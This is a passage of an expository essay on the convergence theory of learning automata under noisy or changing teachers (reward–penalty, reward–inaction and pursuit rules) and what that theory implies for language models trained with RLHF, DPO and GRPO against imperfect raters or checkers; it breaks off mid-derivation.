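# Learning from an unreliable or changing teacher: convergence guarantees from learning automata and their meaning for models trained on human feedback

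## The student and the probabilistic teacher

A learning automaton is a simple mathematical learner. It keeps a probability for each of several possible answers, picks one according to those probabilities, and adjusts them after each approval or disapproval. Engineers and mathematicians have studied such learners since the early 1960s, and many of their proofs concern feedback that is sometimes wrong. Their results are relevant to language models because developers train these models partly on the judgements of people, who make mistakes, disagree and change their minds.

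Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata*, a survey of roughly the field's first decade, explained the idea with a student and a teacher. The student picks an answer to a question from a finite list, and the teacher replies "right" or "wrong". Either reply can follow any answer, so the student cannot tell from a single "right" whether the answer is correct, and has to keep answering and combine the replies. Hommel (2016), in *Learning Automata*, a set of lecture notes on Narendra and Thathachar's later textbook, makes the teacher a professor who sometimes gives false replies, and asks how the student could find the correct answer.

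The student couldn't identify the correct answer without some further condition. The condition in the 1974 survey is that the teacher rejects the correct answer less often than any other answer on the list. This is lenient in one respect, because only the order of the rejection rates matters. A harsh teacher who rejects the correct answer 70% of the time and every other answer 80% of the time meets the condition, even though most of what this teacher says about the correct answer is false. But the condition is also demanding, because it fails if the teacher rejects even one plausible wrong answer slightly less often than the correct one.

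### The model

Suppose there are r possible answers. At step n the learner gives answer i with probability pᵢ(n), and these probabilities add up to 1. Each starts at 1/r because the learner has no reason yet to favour any answer. The teacher disapproves of answer i with probability cᵢ, its penalty probability, and approves with probability dᵢ = 1 − cᵢ, its reward probability. The learner doesn't know the penalty or reward probabilities; the problem would be trivial if it did. After each response from the teacher, an update rule shifts the learner's probabilities, usually towards an answer that has just won approval. The automata papers use the term "random environment" for the teacher and "actions" for the answers.

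In the simplest version, the teacher's response is binary. In other versions, it can be one of a finite set of grades or any number between 0 and 1, and the definitions below carry over to both with minor changes. A teacher is stationary if their penalty probabilities stay the same over time and nonstationary if they change, for example because the teacher grows stricter. Narendra and Thathachar could report only a few specialised results for nonstationary teachers.

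The learner receives a response only to the answer it gave, and it uses no measure of how close one answer is to another. Hill-climbing methods, the main alternative in 1974, adjust a parameter in small steps, so they depend on neighbouring settings giving similar results. An automaton instead adjusts the probability of choosing each answer and can jump from any answer to any other. Narendra and Thathachar counted this as an advantage because the learner need not get stuck on an answer that is merely better than its neighbours.

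The first models of this kind came from mathematical psychology, where Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller used them in the 1950s to describe how organisms learn. In the Soviet Union, Tsetlin studied deterministic machines that move among a fixed set of internal states as responses come in, in *Certain problems in the behavior of finite automata* (1961) and related papers. Varsavskij and Vorontsova then studied machines whose probabilities change after each response, which can work with fewer states, in *On the behavior of stochastic automata with a variable structure* (1963). The theory in the 1974 survey developed from their approach.

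### Four standards of success

How well is a learner doing at step n? The natural measure is the chance that its next answer draws disapproval, which the literature calls the average penalty:

M(n) = p₁(n)c₁ + p₂(n)c₂ + … + pᵣ(n)cᵣ

A learner that always picks each answer with equal probability has a constant average penalty of M₀ = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cᵣ)/r. Ünsal (1998), in *Stochastic Learning Automata*, calls this learner the pure-chance automaton and treats beating it as the minimum requirement for any learner. The lowest possible average penalty is cₘᵢₙ, the smallest of the penalty probabilities. A learner attains it only by always giving the least penalised answer.

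If the teacher penalizes the first of two answers with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.4, a learner that chooses between them with equal probability has an average penalty of 0.3, and the lowest possible average is 0.2. A learner that gives the first answer with probability p has an average penalty of 0.4 − 0.2p, so p determines the average penalty, and vice versa.

Since the responses are random, M(n) is random too. The definitions therefore use its expected value E[M(n)], the average over many imagined runs of the same learner with the same teacher.

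A learner is *expedient* if it beats chance in the long run:

lim E[M(n)] < M₀ as n → ∞

This standard is easy to meet. With the two answers above, a learner that ends up giving the better one 51% of the time meets it, with an average penalty of 0.298.

A learner is *optimal* if it does as well as anything could:

lim E[M(n)] = cₘᵢₙ as n → ∞

In the example that means 0.2 exactly, with the probability of the better answer tending to 1. Between these two standards lies the one that most of the theorems deliver. A learner is *ε-optimal* if, for any ε > 0 however small, some choice of the update rule's parameters gives

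lim E[M(n)] < cₘᵢₙ + ε as n → ∞

The step size, which is how far one response moves the probabilities, is usually the most important parameter. In the example, ε = 0.01 requires an average penalty below 0.21, so the learner has to give the better answer more than 95% of the time. For ε = 0.001, it has to do so more than 99.5% of the time. Smaller steps make the learner more accurate but slow its learning.

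The last standard looks at single steps instead of the limit. A learner is *absolutely expedient* if

E[M(n+1) | p(n)] < M(n)

for every n, for all answer probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and for every set of unequal penalty probabilities that a stationary teacher might have. Wherever the learner stands, its next step lowers the penalty on average. An unlucky response can still push it the wrong way on a particular step.

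Absolute expediency implies ε-optimality when the teacher is stationary. In 1974 every known rule that was ε-optimal with all stationary teachers was also absolutely expedient, and the survey used the two terms as synonyms. The terms are no longer interchangeable, because a faster rule, the pursuit algorithm, is ε-optimal but not absolutely expedient. As described in *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models* (Narendra, Mukhopadyhay and Wang, 2015), it keeps a running estimate of each answer's reward probability and shifts towards the answer with the highest estimate. When its estimates rank the worse of two answers first, each step towards that answer raises the average penalty.

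Why settle for ε-optimality at all? Ünsal wrote that researchers had looked for a general algorithm that ensures optimality and had not found one. Narendra and colleagues give the intuition: if the probabilities of all the other answers go to zero, the learner stops trying them, yet it needs those comparisons to be sure that its choice is the right one. (A learner that keeps tallies, and goes on testing every answer at a rate that shrinks slowly enough, can escape this dilemma with a stationary teacher. The classical automata keep no tallies.)

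Two different learners can have the same expected value, 0.21 in the example. One gives the better answer 95% of the time in every run. The other settles permanently on one answer in each run, as that answer's probability gets so close to 1 that the learner practically stops trying the alternative. It settles on the better answer in 95 runs out of 100 and on the worse one in the other five. This difference matters to a developer who trains a model only once, because the expected value doesn't show which kind of learner produced it.

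### The teacher's favourite and the true answer

None of the four definitions mentions truth. They mention penalty probabilities, and those are facts about the teacher.

Suppose a learner is asked for the capital of Australia, and the teacher rejects "Sydney" 20% of the time and "Canberra" 40% of the time. An optimal learner will end up saying "Sydney" every time, even though the answer is false. The theorem still holds, because the learner's average penalty falls from 0.3, when it chooses between the two at random, to 0.2. In this literature, the "best" answer is the one the teacher penalises least on average, so it is better thought of as the teacher's favourite.

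Even a cleverer learner couldn't tell from the responses alone that something is wrong. Teachers in two classrooms might behave identically, rejecting answer A 20% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, even though A is true in the first classroom and B is true in the second. Given the same responses, any update rule will behave the same way in both classrooms, so if it finds the truth in one, it will miss it in the other. More feedback of the same kind doesn't help, so the student would need information from elsewhere, about the teacher or about Australia.

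The claim that a learner will find the correct answer depends on both a convergence theorem and the 1974 condition. The theorem shows that the learner will settle on the answer the teacher favours, and the condition says that this answer is correct. Mathematics cannot establish the condition, so somebody has to check the teacher. Occasional slips that affect all answers equally bring the penalty probabilities closer together without changing their order, so learning gets slower, whereas a misconception that leads the teacher to prefer "Sydney" reverses the order.

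### Language models and their teachers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, building the response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine all these probabilities. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text. Later they train it on feedback about its own or other models' responses, and the comparison with automata applies to this later training.

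In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect preference labels, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a rater thought better. They then fit a reward model to the labels and use its scores to train the language model (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

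To get from labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores s(A) and s(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, while a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a rater who perceives each response's score with random noise added and picks whichever seems higher. This rater is another probabilistic teacher, one who picks the higher-scoring response more reliably as the difference in scores grows.

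Real raters may err differently. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on training robots from preferences, contrasts the Bradley–Terry teacher with a "mistaken" one who gets easy and hard comparisons wrong at the same rate. Suppose that rate is 10%, A is better than B, and B is better than C. The mistaken teacher prefers A to B with odds of 9 to 1, and B to C with the same odds. Bradley–Terry scores that fit both odds imply odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, but this teacher's odds are 9 to 1 there too. No set of scores can match all three comparisons exactly, although scores can still rank A, B and C in the right order.

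Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises the average of −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function above. Only differences between scores enter, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. The reinforcement learning that follows has the language model generate responses, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the weights to maximise

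average score − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The second term penalizes change in the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the model at the start of this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model with a piece of algebra. The objective just given has an exact solution: the ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(s/β). Zeng and colleagues show how to read this backwards. Writing π for the trained model's probabilities and π₀ for the starting model's,

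s(A) − s(B) = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))

Substituting the right-hand side into the reward model's fitting formula eliminates the scores. The resulting formula uses the language model's own probabilities, so developers can fit those probabilities to the preference labels directly.

The newest method needs no rater. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check a response by comparing the final result with a known one or by running the code. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) cites the expense of human preference signals as one reason for moving to such automatically checked rewards.

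With automatically checked rewards, the teacher is the checking program. This is the closest match to the automaton, since the model produces an answer, receives a binary verdict and its probabilities shift. RLHF has two teachers in a row. The raters teach the reward model, which only fits labels and gives no answers of its own, and the reward model then teaches the language model with graded responses. The reward model is an unusual teacher by the standards of 1974 because it normally gives the same response the same score every time. An automaton can overcome a teacher's random mistakes by asking repeatedly, but once a reward model has learned the raters' mistakes, asking again returns the same mistake. The highest-scoring response can also differ from the best one, because raters on average prefer a worse response or because the reward model misjudges what raters prefer. In DPO the raters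 are the teacher, but the language model learns only from a fixed set of labels they have already produced. It doesn't choose which answers they judge, and it lacks the loop of answering and receiving feedback that defines an automaton.

Even where there is a loop, the match is imperfect. Lambert points out that in the standard setup, a single prompt and response make up a complete episode, with one score for the whole response. This is much like the student answering one question. But the student has only one question and a separate probability for each answer, while a language model uses a single set of weights for many prompts, so an adjustment made for one prompt alters its responses to others. In the terms of the 1974 survey, its training moves parameters rather than probabilities, and so belongs with the hill-climbing methods that automata were supposed to improve on.

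The list of answers is also very long. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁵¹ different responses of ten tokens. The theorems describe the limit as n goes to infinity, but training ends after a finite number of steps, and almost all of those responses will never come up. In a simulation by Narendra and colleagues, a simple automaton took about 500 steps to settle on one of two answers and about 2,000 to settle on one of ten.

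The penalty for departing from the starting model changes the target of training. In the earlier example, the two answers have penalty probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. Suppose approval counts as a reward of 1, disapproval counts as 0, and β is 0.1. If the starting model gives the answers equal probability, the exact solution puts about 88% on the better one, for an average penalty of 0.224, so even perfect training falls short of optimal. If the starting model gives the better answer only 1% of the time, the solution raises this to about 7%, for an average penalty of 0.386. That improves on the starting model's 0.398, as the exact solution always does when the two answers differ. But it is still well above the 0.3 from choosing at random, so a model that perfectly optimizes its training objective can fail to be even expedient.

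## A teacher with a fixed error rate

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong one, and the teacher misjudges 45% of answers. The right answer then has a penalty probability of 0.45 and the wrong one has 0.55. A single reply from this teacher is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. But the teacher is stationary and slightly favours the right answer, so a learner that combines many replies may be able to find it.

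The theorems also require the teacher's errors to be independent. Whenever the learner repeats an answer, the teacher must judge it afresh, with the same 45% chance of a mistake. A developer can come close to this by picking a new rater at random for each reply. If a single rater with a firm misconception judges every reply, the errors aren't independent, because the rater will give the same wrong verdict each time the learner repeats an answer.

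How well the learner does depends mainly on how it treats disapproval.

### Responding to approval and disapproval alike

The reward–penalty rule has one parameter, a step size a between 0 and 1. When the teacher approves of an answer, the learner moves that answer's probability a fraction a of the way towards 1. When the teacher disapproves, the learner moves it the same fraction of the way towards 0, and the other answer takes up the difference. A step can go four ways:

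| Answer given | Teacher's reply | Probability | Change in p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approval | p₁(1 − c₁) | + a p₂ |
| 1 | disapproval | p₁c₁ | − a p₁ |
| 2 | approval | p₂(1 − c₂) | − a p₁ |
| 2 | disapproval | p₂c₂ | + a p₂ |

Multiply each change by its probability, add the four products, and most of the terms cancel:

expected change in p₁ = a(c₂p₂ − c₁p₁)

Here c₁p₁ is how often the learner draws disapproval with answer 1, and c₂p₂ is how often it does so with answer 2. The learner drifts away from whichever answer is costing it more, and the drift stops when the two costs are equal, at

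p₁ = c₂/(c₁ + c₂)

The expected change is linear in p₁, so the expected value of p₁ follows the same equation exactly and approaches this point from any start. With penalty probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, the point is 0.55, so even after thousands of replies the learner gives the right answer only about 55% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.495, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which makes it barely expedient.

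"Right" after answer 1 and "wrong" after answer 2 have the same effect on p₁, so both count as hints in favour of answer 1. With this teacher, 55% of the hints favour the right answer, whatever the learner does. The rule makes p₁ a running average of the hints, weighted towards recent ones, so on average p₁ gets no further than 55%. Smaller steps reduce the fluctuations around 55% but don't change the average. The standard deviation is about 17 percentage points at a = 0.2 and 8 at a = 0.05.

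Psychologists call this behaviour probability matching. *On the Linear Model with Two Absorbing Barriers* (Norman, 1968) describes a model of animal learning with the same arithmetic, in which an animal eventually chooses each side as often as that side holds the reward.

*Multiaction Learning Automata Possessing Ergodicity of the Mean* (Oommen and Thathachar, 1985) extends the result to longer lists of answers. It shows that each answer's long-run share is inversely proportional to its penalty probability cᵢ, and that the average penalty becomes the harmonic mean of the penalty probabilities. The harmonic mean of unequal numbers is always below their ordinary mean, so the rule is expedient with every stationary teacher who has any preference. It can still be far from optimal. In one of the paper's examples, five answers have penalty probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.85, and the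 formula gives the best answer a share of only about 41%. That share reaches 100% only if the teacher never rejects the best answer.

In exchange, the learner never gets stuck on one action. Its starting probabilities have no effect on its long-run behaviour, which helps when a teacher's judgements change.

### Ignoring disapproval

Under the reward–inaction rule, the learner makes the same move after approval and does nothing after disapproval. Bush and Mosteller considered the rule first, and Shapiro and Narendra later arrived at it independently as engineers. Narendra and Thathachar mention that two other researchers called such a learner a "benevolent automaton".

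To find its expected change, take any number of answers and follow answer i. With probability pᵢdᵢ the learner gives answer i and wins approval, and pᵢ rises by a(1 − pᵢ). With probability pⱼdⱼ it gives some other answer j and wins approval, and pᵢ falls by apᵢ. Adding these up over all the other answers gives

expected change in pᵢ = a pᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)

where d̄ = p₁d₁ + … + pᵣdᵣ is the learner's current average rate of approval. This is the replicator equation. Biologists use it for populations in which the types that reproduce faster than average become more common, and it also turns up in the training of language models. Answers that win approval more often than the learner's average gain probability, and the rest lose it. As the learner improves, its average rises, so an answer that was gaining early on may start to lose.

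With two answers, the equation gives a change in p₁ of a(d₁ − d₂)p₁(1 − p₁). If answer 1 is better, this change is positive for every p₁ between 0 and 1, so there is no balance point at 55% or anywhere else short of certainty. The teacher's error rate affects only the speed of learning. A teacher who errs 45% of the time approves of the right answer 10 percentage points more often than the wrong one, while for a teacher who errs 10% of the time the difference is 80 points. On the average path, learning from the first teacher therefore takes eight times as long.

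The average path leads to the right answer. For some years researchers believed that every individual run does too, and they reported reward–inaction as optimal. In their 1974 survey, Narendra and Thathachar corrected this mistake and identified two faulty arguments behind it. Each of them had used the first argument in earlier work with other colleagues.

That argument does not prove that the expected value of p₁ tends to 1. The expected value rises at every step and cannot exceed 1, but such a sequence can converge to a lower limit. With the 45% teacher, an even start and a = 0.2, the expected value of p₁ keeps rising but never exceeds about 0.73.

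The other argument starts from the points where the expected change is zero, which for reward–inaction are p₁ = 0 and p₁ = 1. The expected change is upwards both just above 0 and just below 1, so it moves p₁ away from 0 and towards 1. By this argument, the learner should always leave values near 0 and end at 1.

*When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) explains why the picture of the ball fails here. In many random processes, random jolts eventually knock the process off any unstable resting point, but reward–inaction has no jolts at p₁ = 0. When p₁ is close to 0, the learner almost never gives the right answer, so the teacher almost never gets the chance to approve of it, and only that approval can raise p₁. Lamberton and colleagues call p₁ = 0 a "noiseless trap".

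Mathematicians call 0 and 1 absorbing states because a learner that starts at either of them stays there. A learner that starts between them converges to one of them without ever reaching it. Suppose it starts at 50% and the teacher approves of the wrong answer several times in a row. Each approval multiplies the probability of the right answer by 1 − a. If the run continues, these shrinking probabilities add up to a finite total, so there is a nonzero chance that the learner never gives the right answer again. Lamberton and colleagues prove that this chance is at least (1 − x)^(1/(a d₂)), where x is the starting probability of the right answer and d₂ is the teacher's approval rate for the wrong one. For the 45% teacher at a = 0.05, this lower bound is about 4 in 100 trillion, so it proves little more than that the risk isn't zero.

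No fixed step size makes success certain, so Narendra and Thathachar reclassified reward–inaction and several nonlinear rules, including one by Varsavskij and Vorontsova, as ε-optimal.

### The chance of wrong lock-in

Let w(p) be the probability that the learner ends up on the wrong answer when it currently chooses the right one with probability p. By the law of total probability, w(p) equals the expected value of w after the next step. The boundary values are w(0) = 1 and w(1) = 0. These conditions determine w completely, but no simple formula for it is known in general.

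Norman found a way around this. If a smooth function has the correct values at 0 and 1 and never rises on average from one step to the next, following it to the end of learning shows that it lies on or above w everywhere. If such a function instead never falls on average, it lies on or below w. Norman showed that exponential functions of p/a can meet either condition, and worked out which ones do. For the 45% teacher and an even start, his bounds put the chance of wrong lock-in between 1.5% and 2.0% at a = 0.05, and between 26% and 27% at a = 0.2.

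A rougher method gives a formula that is easier to use. If the steps are small, the learner's path resembles a diffusion, a steady drift with continuous random jitter on top. The drift is proportional to a and the variance of the jitter to a², so small steps favour the drift. From an even start, the standard calculation gives

chance of wrong lock-in ≈ 1 / (1 + e^k), with k = 2(d₁ − d₂) / (a(d₁ + d₂))

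For the 45% teacher k is 0.2/a. The same approximation gives the average time until either answer, right or wrong, reaches a probability of 95%:

| Step size a | Chance of wrong lock-in | Steps until one answer reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27% | about 50 |
| 0.1 | 12% | about 160 |
| 0.05 | 2% | about 440 |
| 0.02 | 0.005% | about 1,250 |

The 45% error rate carries over into the final behaviour of the reward–penalty learner. With reward–inaction, it instead slows learning and leaves some risk of settling permanently on the wrong answer. Narendra and Thathachar observed that setting any given rule to learn faster almost always makes convergence to the wrong answer more likely.

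This tradeoff is reasonable, because a learner that only counted the hints for 440 steps and went with the majority would also be wrong about 2% of the time. Much of the slowness therefore comes from the teacher's errors rather than the learning rule.

How small the step needs to be depends on the teacher's error rate. If the error rate is 10% instead of 45%, Norman's bounds put the risk below 1 in 5,000 even at a = 0.2. If it is 49%, the risk at a = 0.05 is about 31%. "ε-optimal" means that for any given teacher some step size is small enough, but the learner doesn't know the error rate, so it can't tell in advance which step size that is.

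Only the ratio of the two reward probabilities affects the risk. A teacher who approves of the right answer 11% of the time and the wrong one 9% of the time leads the learner to the wrong answer exactly as often as the 45% teacher does, because the learner ignores every rejection and the approvals arrive in the same proportions. Learning takes five times as long, however. If the teacher approves of both answers equally often, the learner still commits to one of them, so its certainty is no evidence that the teacher had a preference. The chance that it commits to a given answer equals that answer's starting probability.

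The chance of wrong lock-in also depends heavily on the starting point. With a = 0.05 and a teacher that errs 45% of the time, the chance is about 45% if the right answer starts with a probability of 10% instead of 50%, and about 92% if it starts at 1%. Reducing that 92% to 5% would require a step size of about 0.0013. Unlike an automaton, a language model begins this kind of training with strong preferences, and some of the responses it rarely gives may be the best ones.

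Norman also calculated how many times, on average, the learner switches between the two answers before settling on one forever. It switches about 190 times at a = 0.05 and about 20 times at a = 0.2.

The learner might escape the trade-off by starting with large steps and shrinking them. Lamberton and colleagues worked out which schedules are safe. With a step of C/(n + C) at time n, the learner settles on the right answer with probability 1 if C is at most 1/d₂. Since d₂ cannot exceed 1, C = 1 is safe with every teacher who prefers the right answer. Steps that shrink more slowly, such as steps proportional to 1/√n, leave some risk of lock-in.

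This kind of safety makes learning very slow. With the 45% teacher and C = 1, the average path takes trillions of steps to get from 50% to 95%. The largest safe value of C, about 2.2, cuts this to nearly two million steps, but choosing it requires knowing how often the teacher approves of the wrong answer. *How fast is the bandit?*, a study of these convergence rates, calls the algorithm very "moral" because increasing C makes the learner faster until it makes the learner fallible.

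Fallibility also increases regret, the preferred measure in later work on such problems. Regret is the total penalty a learner incurs beyond what it would have incurred by always giving the best answer. A learner stuck on the wrong answer with the 45% teacher incurs an extra penalty of 0.1 per step for as long as it runs. *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms* (2015) concludes that fallibility makes the basic rule uncompetitive, since with some teachers its expected regret grows in proportion to time.

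### Which rules improve at every step

Reward–inaction wastes information because it ignores rejections, and a rejection from the 45% teacher is as informative as an approval. A better rule would use rejections and still move toward the right answer. Lakshmivarahan and Thathachar found the exact constraints that such a rule must satisfy.

Their theorem, as Narendra and Thathachar state it, covers a broad class of rules. After approval of answer i, the learner takes an amount fⱼ from every other answer j and gives the total to i. After disapproval, it adds an amount gⱼ to every other answer j and takes the total from i. The amounts can depend in any continuous way on the current probabilities. Such a learner is absolutely expedient if and only if

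f₁/p₁ = f₂/p₂ = … = fᵣ/pᵣ = λ

g₁/p₁ = g₂/p₂ = … = gᵣ/pᵣ = μ

where λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and μ is at least 0 but smaller than pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ) for every answer j. Both λ and μ can vary with the learner's current probabilities.

Within those limits, the learner can change the probability of the answer it has just given by any amount, but it must multiply the probabilities of all the other answers by the same factor, 1 − λ after approval and 1 + μ after disapproval. Their proportions to one another therefore stay the same. This makes sense because the teacher's reply concerned only the answer the learner gave and contains no information about how the others compare. Reward–inaction meets this condition, with λ = a and μ = 0.

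It isn't hard to check that these rules do improve at every step. Repeating the earlier calculation with λ and μ gives

expected change in pᵢ = (λ + μ) pᵢ(dᵢ − d̄)

which is the replicator equation again, with a speed that can vary. The expected fall in the average penalty is then λ + μ times the variance of the reward probabilities among the answers the learner is giving. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only when the learner has settled on one answer or when the teacher likes all its answers equally. The theorem's other half is more surprising: a rule in this class that breaks the condition will, with some teacher and at some point, make the average penalty go up.

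Reward–penalty violates this condition because, with two answers, g₁/p₁ = a·p₂/p₁ and g₂/p₂ = a·p₁/p₂, which are equal only when p₁ = p₂ = 1/2. If a reward–penalty learner with the 45% teacher has reached a 0.9 probability of choosing the right answer, its next step lowers that probability by 0.35a on average.

If any answer's probability pⱼ is close to 0, then pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ) is also close to 0, and the upper limit requires μ to be even smaller. A learner that is nearly certain can therefore hardly react to disapproval. Under rules that guarantee progress at every step, rejections can help the learner learn faster, but they can't help it recover once it is nearly certain of a wrong answer. Conversely, Oommen and Thathachar studied a family of rules, including reward–penalty, in which the learner's expected probabilities eventually stop depending on their starting values, and proved that no rule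 in the family is absolutely expedient.

### Pursuit automata

All the rules so far use each reply once and then forget it. A pursuit automaton keeps a record. Thathachar and Sastry introduced it in the 1980s, and Martin and Tilak (2012), in *On ε-optimality of the pursuit learning algorithm*, set out a standard version:

1. Try each answer a few times, and record how often the teacher approved of it.
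2. Choose an answer according to the current probabilities, and hear the teacher's reply.
3. Update the approval rate on record for that answer.
4. Find the answer with the highest recorded rate, and move the probabilities a fraction λ of the way towards giving that answer every time.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the learner has just given answer B and been told it was right, but answer A has the better record. A reward–inaction learner would move towards B, whereas a pursuit learner would move towards A. The latest reply affects the pursuit learner's direction only if it changes which answer has the better record. The pursuit learner therefore fluctuates much less and can take larger steps. In simulations that Martin and Tilak cite, an estimator algorithm of this type needed about 87% fewer steps than a direct rule to reach the same accuracy.

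Savings aren't always that large. With the 45% teacher, reward–inaction needs about 440 steps to get the risk of a wrong choice down to 2%. Even the most efficient stopping rule, given the error rate in advance, needs about 190 replies on average, so no method could save much more than half at that level of risk.

A pursuit learner's weak point is its early record. After ten tries of each answer with the 45% teacher, the wrong answer has the higher approval rate about a quarter of the time. While an answer trails, each step multiplies its probability by 1 − λ, so the learner tries it less and less. If the right answer starts at 50% and never regains the lead, it gets only about ten more tries on average at λ = 0.05, and about 50 at λ = 0.01, in which to improve its record. In *A formal proof of the ε-optimality of absorbing continuous pursuit algorithms*, Zhang, Granmo and colleagues (2014)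 similarly note that relying on estimates makes these learners fast, but that the estimates are poor when some answers get too few tries.

This also makes it hard to prove that pursuit works. The estimates depend on which answers the learner tries, and the learner uses the estimates to choose what to try. From the late 1980s onwards, researchers published several proofs that pursuit is ε-optimal, all following much the same plan. They showed that the learner tries every answer many times, argued that the estimates must then be close to the true reward probabilities, and concluded that from some point on the best answer has the highest estimate. While it does, the probability of choosing it rises at every step, so that probability must approach 1.

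Martin and Tilak found a gap in the third step. The law of large numbers, the theorem that averages settle down as observations accumulate, shows that the best answer is very likely to be in the lead at any single late moment. But the argument works only if the best answer stays in the lead at every later moment. For example, a train that is on time with 99% probability each day, independently of other days, has only about a 37% chance of being on time for 100 days in a row. Other papers had made a slightly different mistake by treating the lead at a single moment as if it guaranteed a probability near 1 at that moment. Later papers had copied the incomplete arguments word for word.

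Martin and Tilak fix this by shrinking the step size over time. At time t they set λ = 1 − θ^(1/t), where θ is a constant between about 0.37 and 1. With θ = 0.5, the first three steps are 0.5, 0.29 and 0.21, and after that λ falls roughly as 0.7/t. No answer's probability can then fall faster than about t^(−0.7), so the learner keeps trying every answer without limit. The chance that an answer's estimate is badly off falls exponentially with the number of times the learner has tried it. They show that the sum of this chance over all future times is finite for the best answer, and the same bound works for the others. So after enough steps, the chance that the estimates will ever again be in the wrong order becomes arbitrarily small, and the rest of the old argument holds.

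The sum in their proof does not converge when the step is fixed, so the version people use has no proof, although the difference may matter little in practice. Martin and Tilak suggest holding the step constant for a set period and then shrinking it.

B. John Oommen, one of the researchers behind the earlier proofs, accepted the criticism in the 2014 paper with Zhang and Granmo. They acknowledge that he and others had relied on the argument for almost three decades, and they offer a proof for a modified learner with a fixed step. When any answer's probability passes a threshold close to 1, this learner sets it to 1 and stops. The proof requires only that the best answer have a high probability of leading at each later moment, not that it lead at all of them. From this, Zhang and colleagues argue that the best answer's probability rises on average. They then bound the chance of success with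 exponential functions, much as Norman did for reward–inaction.

The averaging step in this proof looks open to question. It uses the overall probability that the estimates are in the right order, as if this did not depend on the learner's current probabilities. But a learner that leans heavily towards the wrong answer usually does so because its estimates are in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues name this dependence as the open problem. They also say that nobody has explained why ordinary pursuit with a fixed step does as well as it does in experiments.

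Those experiments are encouraging, and they show that a close second-best answer can slow a learner more than six extra answers do. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a pursuit learner took about 650 steps on average to settle when the four answers had reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding six more answers, none with a probability above 0.5, raised this to about 1,900 steps. With only four answers, but with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.76 for the best two, the learner took about 3,200 steps.

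A pursuit automaton resembles a language model trained with RLHF more closely than the older automata do. Its record of approval rates corresponds to the reward model, and its answer probabilities correspond to the language model. In both cases, the push towards the highest-scoring answer is just as strong when the scores are based on little evidence.

Unlike a reward model that developers fit once and leave alone, a pursuit learner keeps updating its record. If it overrates a wrong answer, it gives that answer often, and the teacher's feedback soon corrects the rating. Its lasting mistakes come from underrating the right answer, which it then stops trying. A fixed reward model can go on overrating wrong answers as well as underrating right ones, because no rater corrects its scores.

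## A language model trained against a faulty checker

A program that checks a language model's answers during training may reject a right answer, perhaps because the model wrote "0.5" and the answer key has "1/2". The share of right answers it rejects is its false-negative rate. It may also accept a wrong answer, such as buggy code that passes a short list of tests. The share of wrong answers it accepts is its false-positive rate.

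Do these mistakes only slow the model down, or can they change where it ends up? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that this depends on a single number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers the checker passes. A perfect checker has J = 1, a checker that passes right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0, and one that is always wrong has J = −1. For an automaton with one right and one wrong answer, J is d₁ − d₂, the difference between their reward probabilities. The 45% teacher has a J of 0.1.

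Real checkers usually do better than that. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates for two checkers on the same set of maths problems. A rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.9. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.5.

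### How the training works

Rad and colleagues study group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the most common algorithm for this kind of training. For each prompt it does the following:

1. The model writes a group of responses, for example eight.
2. The checker gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
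4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

Unlike the reward–inaction rule, GRPO uses rejections. If two of eight responses pass, each of the two has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the other six has an advantage of about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

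Most versions also include clipping, which limits how far an update can change the probability of any token. Some add the penalty for departing from the starting model.

### How the probability of a wrong answer moves

For a prompt with one right and one wrong answer, the model stores a score z that sets the probability of the wrong answer, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training adjusts z rather than p directly.

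Raising z slightly raises the log-probability of the wrong answer by 1 − p per unit and lowers that of the right answer by p per unit. The model gives the wrong answer with probability p and the right one with probability 1 − p. If A(right) and A(wrong) are their average advantages and η is the step size, then

expected change in z = −η p(1 − p)[A(right) − A(wrong)]

The checker passes the right answer more often than the wrong one by J, so their average rewards differ by J. Step 3 divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes the difference in advantage J/σ. Finally, a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Putting this together gives

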